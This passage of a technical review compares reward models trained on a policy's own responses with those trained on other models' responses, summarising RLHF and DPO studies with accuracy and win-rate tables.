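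These gains come from using the reward model to choose among attempts, not to train agents, which Xia and colleagues left to future work. By the formula for best-of-N, choosing from five attempts moves the output at most 0.81 nats from the original agent, while Stiennon and colleagues' trained policies moved 14 to 18 nats. The experiment therefore gives little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The baseline is also weak, since it does not show how much better the chosen attempt was than a random one of the five.

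Four of the five agents were Llama models, like the one that produced the training data. The fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 7.2 points on average but lost 31.7 on a set of tasks that involve looking up information with tools, by far the largest drop in the experiment. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this drop, though one result can't establish that the change of model family caused it. The result also isn't evidence for training on responses from a variety of models, because a single model wrote all the data.

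*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) did train policies. The researchers wanted models that answer questions about images to decline when an image is too ambiguous to support a safe answer. They trained two small reward models, both built on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on the same 3,000 worked responses. One, a process reward model, learned from a label for each step (describing the image, judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and answering). The other, an outcome reward model, learned only from a label on the final answer.

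The table gives the share of ambiguous images on which each policy declined because of the ambiguity, as judged by GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 55.4% | 63.6% |

GPT, Gemini and Claude models wrote the 3,000 responses, so the data were foreign to the Qwen policy as well as to Gemma. Only the reward model's network came from the Qwen family. Reddy and colleagues present the Gemma result as transfer to another family, but Gemma's smaller gain does not measure how much is lost by moving away from matched data. The outcome reward model trained on the same responses lowered Gemma's score, so here the labelling method mattered more than who wrote the responses.

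The team also fine-tuned both policies on 1,000 of the reward models' training responses before reinforcement learning, mainly to teach them the format. That brought the policies' writing closer to the reward models' data, whereas the usual way to create a match is to change the data. The 4.6-point gain for Gemma is about 43 of the 931 test questions. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and no human checked the judgments.

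### Ready-made reward models in open recipes

Teams outside the large companies often reuse reward models because they can't afford labellers. In 2024, Dong and colleagues trained theirs on public datasets, which included UltraFeedback, conversations generated by various open models, and pairs of responses on mathematics, coding and safety. Most of the text did not come from their policy, a version of LLaMA-3-8B they had fine-tuned, although the reward model was also from the Llama 3 family.

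In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model, which had been trained mostly on other models' responses, ranked them, and the team trained the policy by DPO on pairs of the best and the worst. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.2% to 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for DPO on a fixed public dataset.

When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, which was trained on a narrower set of public data, the win rate fell to 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the mathematics, coding and safety pairs they added, and also to their model's stronger base network. The added data covered more subjects as well as more models, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

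Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, through seven stages and then ran reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which they used as released. In describing this stage, they do not say which models wrote the responses used to train the Skywork model. The policy cannot have been one of them, because it did not exist until Chang and colleagues trained it, but other GLM models may have contributed.

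The final stage raised the policy's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative writing prompts. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

This result required a careful choice of prompts. With HelpSteer3, a public dataset of varied and complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with many constraints and prompts for agents were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not score the responses reliably. Chang and colleagues settled on 75,815 simpler prompts and added a penalty for length. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of the tasks, but they did not test whether labels on their own policy's responses would have let them use the harder prompts.

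## The case for mixing the two sources

Pairs of the policy's own responses expose a reward model to the policy's current mistakes, and pairs from other models expose it to a wider range of answers. Several teams have found that mixing the two trains a better policy than either source alone. Most of this evidence comes from DPO, which has no separate reward model. Some of it should hold for reward models too, but some depends on how DPO uses its pairs.

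### What DPO results can say about reward models

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, distinguish the explicit reward of a separate reward model from an implicit reward. DPO computes the implicit one from the policy itself,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

and puts it into the same Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods therefore fit the same labels in the same way. A set of comparisons that is too noisy or too narrow for one will usually be poor material for the other.

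Training a reward model changes the scores it gives to responses, while DPO changes how likely the policy is to write them. Suppose training should raise the predicted probability that labellers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ from 50% to 88%. A reward model only has to move the two scores 2 points apart. DPO, at a $\beta$ of 0.1, has to raise the ratio of $y_w$'s probability to $y_l$'s to about 485 million times its value under the starting model. The policy learns to write the words of the preferred response and to avoid those of the rejected one. If another model wrote the preferred response, DPO pushes the policy towards that model's text.

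Another model's response in a training pair can help or harm a DPO policy directly, but it affects a reinforcement learning policy only through the reward model's scores. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also doesn't use a reward model to score new responses, so it is a poor test of how accurately a reward model would score them.

### How a mixture could help a reward model

The earlier worked example shows what a mixture might add. Foreign responses have $x = 0, 1, 2$, the policy's have $x = 2, 3, 4$, and true quality is $4x - x^2$. The cubic reward model has three parameters, but foreign labels fix only two quality gaps, so a model trained on them alone could rank all the policy's pairs wrongly. Matched labels also fix only two gaps, so a model trained on them alone could be wrong on small $x$. Together the two sets fix four gaps, and only the true curve fits them all.

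A linear reward model gets no such benefit, because the opposite trends in the two halves of its data cancel. Mixing helps only if the reward model is flexible enough to be accurate in both regions.

Pairs with one response of each kind also matter, because the loss compares scores only within a pair. Pairs of two foreign responses and pairs of two policy responses give no direct evidence about how the groups compare. In the example, the groups share $x = 2$, which links them. Without an overlap, a flexible reward model could add 3 points to every foreign-looking response and fit all the pairs equally well. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards a foreign style without evidence that the style is better.

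Pairs with one response from each group can correct this if each group wins some of the time. If the other model's response always wins, the reward model can keep lowering its loss by raising its bonus for text that looks like the other model's. Once that bonus reaches 5 points, the gradient on a pair of otherwise equal responses has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, and the reward model learns very little more about quality.

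### Mixing whole datasets

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used a mixture in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. For prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning, their preference data included 96,911 pairs from other models and 19,444 pairs that they classed as on-policy, about one in six of the total. In their ablation, including the model's own responses gave a better average result than using only other models' responses. This supports adding some of the model's own responses but does not show what share is best.

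Later papers cite this work for seemingly opposite claims. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among studies that support on-policy samples, while Li and Khashabi list it among those that found little gain from on-policy training. Both claims can be true because the first concerns the source of the pairs and the second concerns the small gap between PPO and DPO.

Li and Khashabi ran a more controlled test with SIMPLEMIX, which draws half its data from each source. They started from Tülu 3's supervised model and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used prompts from the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The datasets' own responses served as foreign data, and each starting model wrote the matched data. Every run used the same number of pairs, so the mixture did not have more data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

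| Training pairs | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Foreign only | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Matched only | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The two single-source runs differ by at most a point, and the mixture scores highest in every column. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over the single sources matches only the Tülu 3 columns; averaged over both models, the gain is about 4.5 points. SIMPLEMIX also beat two more complicated methods of combining the sources by 1.5 to 3.4 points. One of them was HyPO, which Song and colleagues proposed alongside their work on coverage.

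The two single sources nearly tie overall, but each does better on different tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matched pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than foreign pairs on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding. Foreign pairs were ahead by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that longer answers did not explain the split.

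These results suggest that training on the policy's own responses helps where an answer is objectively right or wrong, and training on other models' responses helps where people's tastes differ. The mathematics result agrees with the reward model comparison in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, where only the reward model trained on the policy's own responses improved the policy. But the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each category is small, and a language model judged even the mathematics answers. The advantage of other models' responses on creative writing may also come partly from DPO, which pushes the policy towards better writers' text in a way that a reward model does not do directly.

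Variety alone did not explain the gain. The researchers tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself, either by asking it for different answers or by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Asking for variety lowered the win rate to 21.4%, below the untrained model's 24.4%, and temperatures of 1 to 3 gave 26% to 27%. The responses were more varied but worse, with average scores from the labelling model between −9.4 and −10.8, compared with −3.4 for the mixture.

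They also tested ways to select pairs from other models. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward usually beat keeping those the starting model was most likely to have written, so for DPO, at least, quality was a more useful criterion than resemblance to the policy's own text. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of matched data improved on the unfiltered mixture. Equal shares did best among the ratios they tried, but they caution that they could not search all the training settings and that the best setting may differ between data sources.

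### Mixing within a pair

He and colleagues put one response from each source in every pair. They also started with Tülu 3's supervised model. For each prompt, they took four responses from that model and four from a pool of other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They formed four pairs per prompt and kept the distribution of score gaps within pairs the same in every set-up.

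Pairs with one response of each kind had the best average across benchmarks, 1.4 points above foreign pairs alone and 2.6 above matched pairs alone. Foreign pairs beat matched pairs by about 1.2 points, whereas Li and Khashabi found matched pairs slightly ahead for the same starting model. The two teams used different labellers, prompts and benchmarks, and either gap is small enough that those choices could reverse it.

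The team then kept the shares equal but took all the preferred responses from one source. The table shows the results on three benchmarks, with the starting model's scores for comparison.

| Training pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own response always preferred | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
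| Foreign response always preferred | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When the other model's response was always the preferred one, training left the policy slightly worse on average than it was before. He and colleagues attribute this collapse to the DPO loss, which keeps lowering the probability of the policy's own text. A reward model would not collapse in this way, because training it doesn't change the policy.

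That explanation does not cover the other one-sided set-up, in which DPO raised the probability of the policy's own text and the average still fell by 6 points. The researchers suspect that in both set-ups the policy learns to recognise the style of its own responses, which all come from one model, instead of learning what makes an answer good. A reward model could learn the same shortcut, which would appear as the growing bonus described above. The evidence for the shortcut is indirect, though. The one-sided pairs matched high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, so they may also have had larger score gaps than the balanced pairs, and the team found elsewhere that large gaps hurt performance.

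Mixing also accounted for a small part of the gain from the paper's full recipe, which combined better scoring, pairs and prompts and raised the average by 5.3 points. The step that introduced mixed pairs added about 0.65 points, and changing the scoring method added 1.8. The steps were added in a fixed order, so mixing might have contributed more if it had come earlier.

### Mixing within a response

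In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) mix the two sources within a single response. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first two to eight tokens, and the policy writes the rest. The method is based on their finding that a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens of an answer correlates strongly (0.81) with its score for the whole answer. In one example, the policy refused to describe a specific event, but when given the opening words "A few years ago", it wrote a detailed account.

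The two numbers tracked for Gemma-2-9B-it were the average score from a reward model and the consistency weight, which measures how typical each token is of the policy. The policy's own text usually has a consistency weight above 0.9, and other models' text has one below 0.6.

| Source of responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
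| Gemma alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen alone | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen's opening, Gemma's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

A few foreign tokens captured about three quarters of the gain in reward with almost no loss of consistency. The comparison slightly favours the mixture, because Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own method but took those for matched pairs from earlier work. The method could also supply data for reward models, since the continued responses are better than the policy's usual ones but still resemble them, though the paper does not test this.

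One mixture lowered the policy's score on Arena-Hard from 21.2% to 16.4%. The team had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses plus one Qwen response per prompt, using a loss that gives less weight to text unlike the policy's. The same loss also did badly with Llama on the InCo-DPO data, so the loss, rather than the mixture, may have caused the drop.

### When foreign pairs win outright

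In the same project, a model's own pairs did not always work better than pairs from another model. For a version of Mistral-7B that had only supervised fine-tuning, pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a clearly higher AlpacaEval win rate than the model's own pairs. The model's own pairs gave higher win rates for two models that had already had more training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (48.1% against 46.9%) and Gemma-2-9B-it (68.4% against 65.8%). Wang and colleagues reason that the shift to another model's text does less harm to a model with little prior training, so the higher quality of Qwen's answers matters more.

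High-quality pairs from another model were not enough for Gemma. When Athene-70B, another large open model, wrote the pairs, Gemma's win rate was 57.2%, 11 points lower than with its own pairs.

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question over two rounds of DPO. The foreign pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the current policy wrote new responses for the matched pairs before each round. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

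| Pairs in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (supervised version) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Foreign | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Matched | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Foreign, then foreign | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Foreign, then matched | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Matched, then foreign | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Matched, then matched | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

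Llama did best on its own pairs throughout, and Phi-2 hardly improved with any data. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' pairs as from its own in the first round, but after that it gained four times as much from its own. It did best when trained on both sources in sequence. Zephyr is also a supervised fine-tune of Mistral-7B, so its result and the one from Wang and colleagues are closer to one case measured twice than to two independent ones.

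Sun and colleagues propose that a policy first needs varied data to learn what people prefer, then high-quality data to refine its answers. To tell which stage a policy is in, they compare its responses with other models' responses on 2,000 prompts, which takes about 3% of the compute of one pass through the training data. If the other models' responses win more often, they train on pairs from those models. This rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models with three starting points each. In several cases the two sources differed by less than a point, on models with win rates below 10%.

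The pattern was less stable with SLiC-HF, another method with no reward model, than with DPO. Llama's win rate fell to 12.7% after training on foreign pairs and then matched pairs, whereas the same order had taken it to 40.6% with DPO. Because changing the loss made this much difference, results from DPO may not hold for a reward model.

### Which policies gain most

These results suggest that other models' responses may help most when they are much better than the policy's own and the policy is still easily changed. Mistral met both conditions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma also had access to better responses from other models, but they had already been through more training, and pairs of their own responses worked better.

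One experiment counts against the argument about quality. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written. After a correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's answers to the preferred answers in UltraFeedback 59% of the time, but the two answers in each pair were more alike than in UltraFeedback. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback pairs added only 3.0. An untrained policy may gain more from contrast within pairs than from the quality of the answers. Contrast should matter to a reward model too, since a label on two similar responses carries little information.

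Tajwar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2024, finding that on-policy sampling helped most when the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. But they used "on-policy sampling" to mean drawing new responses throughout training and scoring them with a fixed reward model. In a test that rewarded short answers, PPO shortened its answers faster when it drew new samples more often. When the reward favoured answers of typical length, the sampling frequency made little difference. A policy that resamples constantly can move towards unfamiliar answers in small steps, while a model trained with DPO on one batch of its own pairs can learn only from its starting answers.

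In one of their tests, they trained a reward model on a lopsided mixture. They cut each training response to a random, usually short, length with 95% probability, and the other 5% came unaltered from the starting model. PPO training against this reward model still shortened the policy's answers. But length is a very simple quality, and they did not vary the proportions, so the test does not show how much the 5% contributed.

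The hypothesis has to change for reward models, because a reward model does not copy the answers it learns from. The value of other models' pairs should depend on how far the policy will move from its starting model. A weak policy soon writes answers unlike those in the first pairs sampled from it, and pairs from other models may already cover those new answers. A strong policy that stays close to its starting model has less use for other models' pairs. The four DPO studies cannot test this prediction, because none trained a separate reward model on different mixtures and then ran reinforcement learning against it.

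## Does matching the policy raise measured accuracy?

Reward models are usually less accurate on responses unlike those they were trained on, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. However, most tests change the prompts and the labellers as well as the models that wrote the responses, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop a developer could avoid by training on the policy's own responses. Accuracies on different test sets also aren't directly comparable, because people find some pairs harder to judge than others.

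### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on three public datasets: UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models. They used three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested each reward model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five other datasets.

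They also compared explicit reward models, the standard kind, with the implicit ones that DPO produces. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of base model and training dataset.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from its own dataset | Pairs from the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The explicit models lost about 10 points on average, but the loss ranged from 3 to 14 points depending on the dataset and the base model. The implicit models lost about 13.

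A second test kept the prompts fixed and changed the responses. The team trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, then collected new responses to the validation prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from the Llama-3-8B policy that Dong and colleagues had trained with several rounds of DPO. Neither model had written any of the training data. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the procedure that had produced UltraFeedback's labels. A developer faces a similar situation when applying a reward model trained on public data to a new policy, before and after some optimisation.

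The explicit reward model was again more accurate than the implicit one on the new responses. Lin and colleagues plot these accuracies as bars without giving the numbers, so there is no precise figure for the drop in the best-controlled test. The new pairs also differed from UltraFeedback's in more than which models wrote them. They were probably closer in quality, because each new test set came from a single model, whereas UltraFeedback's pairs usually compare two different models.

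### Why implicit reward models lose more

Across the tests on mixed datasets, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and 95% on unfamiliar data. The size of this gap is surprising because both kinds of model can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that explicit and implicit reward models generalize differently because they compute scores differently. An explicit model multiplies a weight vector by the network's internal representation of the whole response, so training that raises one response's score tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations, even if they use different words. An implicit model adds up the log probabilities of the response's tokens, so raising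 its score for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

Explicit and implicit reward models were trained on UltraFeedback with six language models, then tested on paraphrased or translated versions of the responses in its test set. The explicit models usually did better on the altered responses. On two mathematics datasets and one coding dataset, where the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better.

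They also ruled out a competing explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and an explicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model chose the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but couldn't write any correct routes itself.

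Another model's response often makes the same points as the policy's in different words and formatting, the kind of change that hurts implicit reward models most. Their drop in accuracy on unfamiliar responses therefore probably overstates the drop for a separate reward model.

### Two figures from a survey

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report two figures for how much worse reward models do on unfamiliar responses. The first is a fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The second is a drop of up to 7% for implicit reward models on responses from a different policy. The original papers show that neither figure measures the effect of changing the model that writes the responses.

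The 65.69% comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an existing reward model on summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, then translated the text into French, Spanish and German and averaged the results.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
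| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Changing the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as changing the prompts did, which supports the view that the source of the responses matters. But translation changes the wording much more than switching from one English-language model to another does, and it leaves the content the same. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to the effect of using other models' responses.

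In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues used random words to vary the size of the shift. When they altered only some of the words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they altered most of them, its confidence fell too. If policy training has a similar effect, a reward model could be overconfident just as the policy starts to drift.

The 7% is the largest gap Lin and colleagues found between the implicit and explicit models in any of their tests, so it is a difference between two reward models on the same data, not between one reward model's results on two kinds of responses.

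### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect reward model disagrees with some labels because labels are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its probability of agreeing with a single label is $\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in true quality between the two responses. This limits expected accuracy to about 60% for a gap of 0.4 and about 82% for a gap of 1.5. Two responses from one policy tend to be similar, so the gap between them is usually smaller than the gap between responses from different models.

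Suppose every pair in a test set has the same gap, with ceiling $c$, and the reward model ranks a share $q$ of the pairs correctly. Its measured accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = qc + (1-q)(1-c),$$

because a wrong ranking still matches the label whenever the label is wrong too. The table applies the formula to two invented results.

| | Pairs from one policy | Pairs from different models |
|---|---|---|
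| Quality gap | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling | 60% | 82% |
| Measured accuracy | 58% | 72% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 91% | 85% |

The reward model with 58% measured accuracy is a better judge of its own test set than the model with 72%. A developer who compared only those two figures would conclude the opposite.

Small gaps also make improvements harder to detect. Raising the share of correctly ranked pairs from 80% to 90% adds 2 points of measured accuracy at a gap of 0.4 and 6 points at a gap of 1.5. If each reward model is tested on its own sample of pairs, a 2-point difference reaches two standard errors at about 5,000 pairs per model, and a 6-point difference at about 400. A real gain from matching could therefore easily go undetected on a modest test set.

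In real test sets the gaps vary and are unknown, but repeated labels give a rough estimate of the ceiling. If two labellers judge a pair independently, they agree with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. An agreement rate of 65% therefore implies a ceiling of 77% if all the gaps are equal. If the gaps vary, the ceiling is lower, though never below the agreement rate itself. The ceiling is therefore between 65% and 77% for the pairs on which Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 65% of the time, and between 80% and 89% for the easiest pairs, on which they agreed 80% of the time.

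Labels from an answer key don't have this problem. Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains both votes from Chatbot Arena and pairs in which a single model wrote one correct and one incorrect answer. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 67% of the votes and chose the correct answer in 69% of the single-model pairs. A perfect model would score 100% on the single-model pairs but considerably less on the votes, so Athene has much more room to improve on the single-model pairs.

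### Comparing reward models on the same pairs

The comparison is fairer if the test set stays the same while the training data change. Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B as an explicit reward model allow this comparison. Each row of the table is a training set and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
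| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback is 3 points less accurate on the Arena votes than on UltraFeedback. The reward model trained on Arena votes does no better on them, so the drop more likely comes from noisier labels or pairs of responses closer in quality than from unfamiliar data.

On HH-RLHF, by contrast, the reward models trained on the other datasets score 12 to 16 points lower than the one trained on HH-RLHF itself. All of HH-RLHF's responses come from one company's models, so this gap is what we would expect if matching mattered a lot. But the evidence isn't clean, because the HH-RLHF reward model also learned from the same kinds of prompts and the same labellers as its test set. The datasets also differ in size, from 22,000 pairs for Arena to 340,000 for UltraFeedback.

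A cleaner test would use the same prompts and the same judge throughout. The developer would sample pairs of responses from the policy and from other models, train one reward model on each source, with equal model sizes and numbers of pairs, and test both on held-out pairs from each source. The difference in accuracy on the policy's pairs would measure the gain from matching, and the difference on the other models' pairs would measure the loss in breadth. Collecting several labels per test pair would show how close each accuracy is to the maximum that label noise allows. The policy's test pairs should also come from several stages of training, since a reward model that matches the starting model may not match a later checkpoint.

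*Reasoning over mathematical objects* has three reward models suited to testing whether matching the policy raises accuracy, but the accuracy gains it describes were measured on held-out data from each model's own training source. We can't tell from those gains which reward model judged the policy's responses best.

### Breadth in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks usually draw their responses from many models. Preference Proxy Evaluations, for example, uses 20 models, which form 190 possible pairs. A reward model that became much better at judging one policy's responses would score only slightly higher on such a benchmark, and might score lower if its training made it worse at judging the other models' responses.

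Reward models can also score well on such a benchmark by recognising which models tend to win. Athene-RM-70B's ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.93 with the voters' ranking, even though it agreed with only two thirds of individual votes. That ability is of little use in reinforcement learning, where every response comes from the same policy.

Frick and colleagues' experiment supports this distinction. They had nine existing reward models each label Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of that policy on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with how well its policy did in those votes.

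However, of the measures tried on the human votes, a reward model's accuracy on individual votes best predicted the policies' results. Accuracy on pairs of responses from many models therefore helped predict the results of training a policy that had written none of them. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark that many developers used to choose reward models, correlated negatively with the policies' results. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt also predicted the results better than its average performance did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

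The experiment can't show what matching would have added, because it did not vary the source of the reward models' training responses. Nine reward models are also few for a correlation, and one round of DPO on the starting model's responses leaves little room for drift. The best policy was rated 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the untrained policy, and four of the nine trained policies were rated slightly below the untrained one.

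Lin and colleagues found a similar link when they used their reward models to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. Gemma-2B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 5.9% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one, which had been less accurate on unfamiliar data. However, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the rank correlation between RewardBench-style accuracy and best-of-N results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

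### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported that in question-answering experiments, policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with highly accurate ones, which they called the accuracy paradox. Accuracy and policy quality also diverged for West-of-N, a method that builds training pairs from the policy's own best and worst responses.

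Equally accurate reward models can also give different results. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes reward models that performed alike on familiar data but gave very different rewards to a policy's outputs. The cubic reward models in the earlier worked example behave the same way.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict on two responses instead of giving each a number. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then used its labels to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these gave only an answer, and the others wrote out their reasoning first.

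The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But when the judges trained policies to write stories, with new pairs from the current policy at each step, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold judge. In a separate test with one reasoning judge, a copy saved earlier in its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a stronger policy than a copy saved later, with 82.3%.

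Raychev and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on human-written stories, but during training the judges scored the policies' stories. A judge could become more accurate on human-written stories while becoming less accurate on the policy's. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had no reliable record of how often each judge agreed with the gold judge on the policies' stories.

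There are also reasons to doubt the ranking itself. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have shared some of their biases. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies, it preferred the answer-only side 42 times, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with an answer-only judge began with the same line, so a high rating from the gold judge didn't mean varied writing. The reasoning and answer-only judges were also trained with different methods, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of reasoning.

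Where an answer key exists, developers can check accuracy on the policy's own responses throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes such a check on 25,600 responses per run. The researchers had calibrated their judge on answers from four other models and then frozen it. The average error in its stated probabilities on the policy's responses was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler judge built on the same network. The better judge improved the policy less than its accuracy might suggest, because on some groups of responses neither judge gave the policy a useful signal.

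## Does matching the policy produce a better policy?

Matching the policy probably produces a better policy, although the experiments that support this are small. In the direct comparisons, a reward model that learned only from other models' responses trained a worse policy than one that learned from the policy's own. West-of-N, the closest early test, is limited evidence because it changed the labels and the quality gaps as well as the source of the responses.

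### How West-of-N works

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model could improve by learning from the policy's own responses without new human labels.

The team split a dataset of human comparisons in half. They trained a base preference model on one half to read two responses side by side and predict which one people would prefer. The starting model then wrote 64 responses to each prompt in the other half. The base model compared these in 32 random pairs, then compared winners with winners and losers with losers until one best and one worst response remained. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. The team then trained an ordinary reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and best-worst pairs.

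The experiments used three datasets: the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The policy and the reward model were both T5 models with 11 billion parameters for the first two datasets, and both Gemma models with 2 billion parameters for UltraFeedback.

The new pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3 points, whereas doubling the human data usually adds about 1 point. The policies improved too. When GPT-4 compared policies trained with PPO on the summaries, it preferred the West-of-N policy to one whose reward model had learned from all the human pairs.

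The table shows an ablation on the summaries. For each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model chose one of 64 responses, and a separate preference model compared that choice with a single response from the starting model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the preference model favoured the reward model's choice.

| Training pairs for the reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
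|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random policy responses, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best of 64 against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

### Was it the match that helped?

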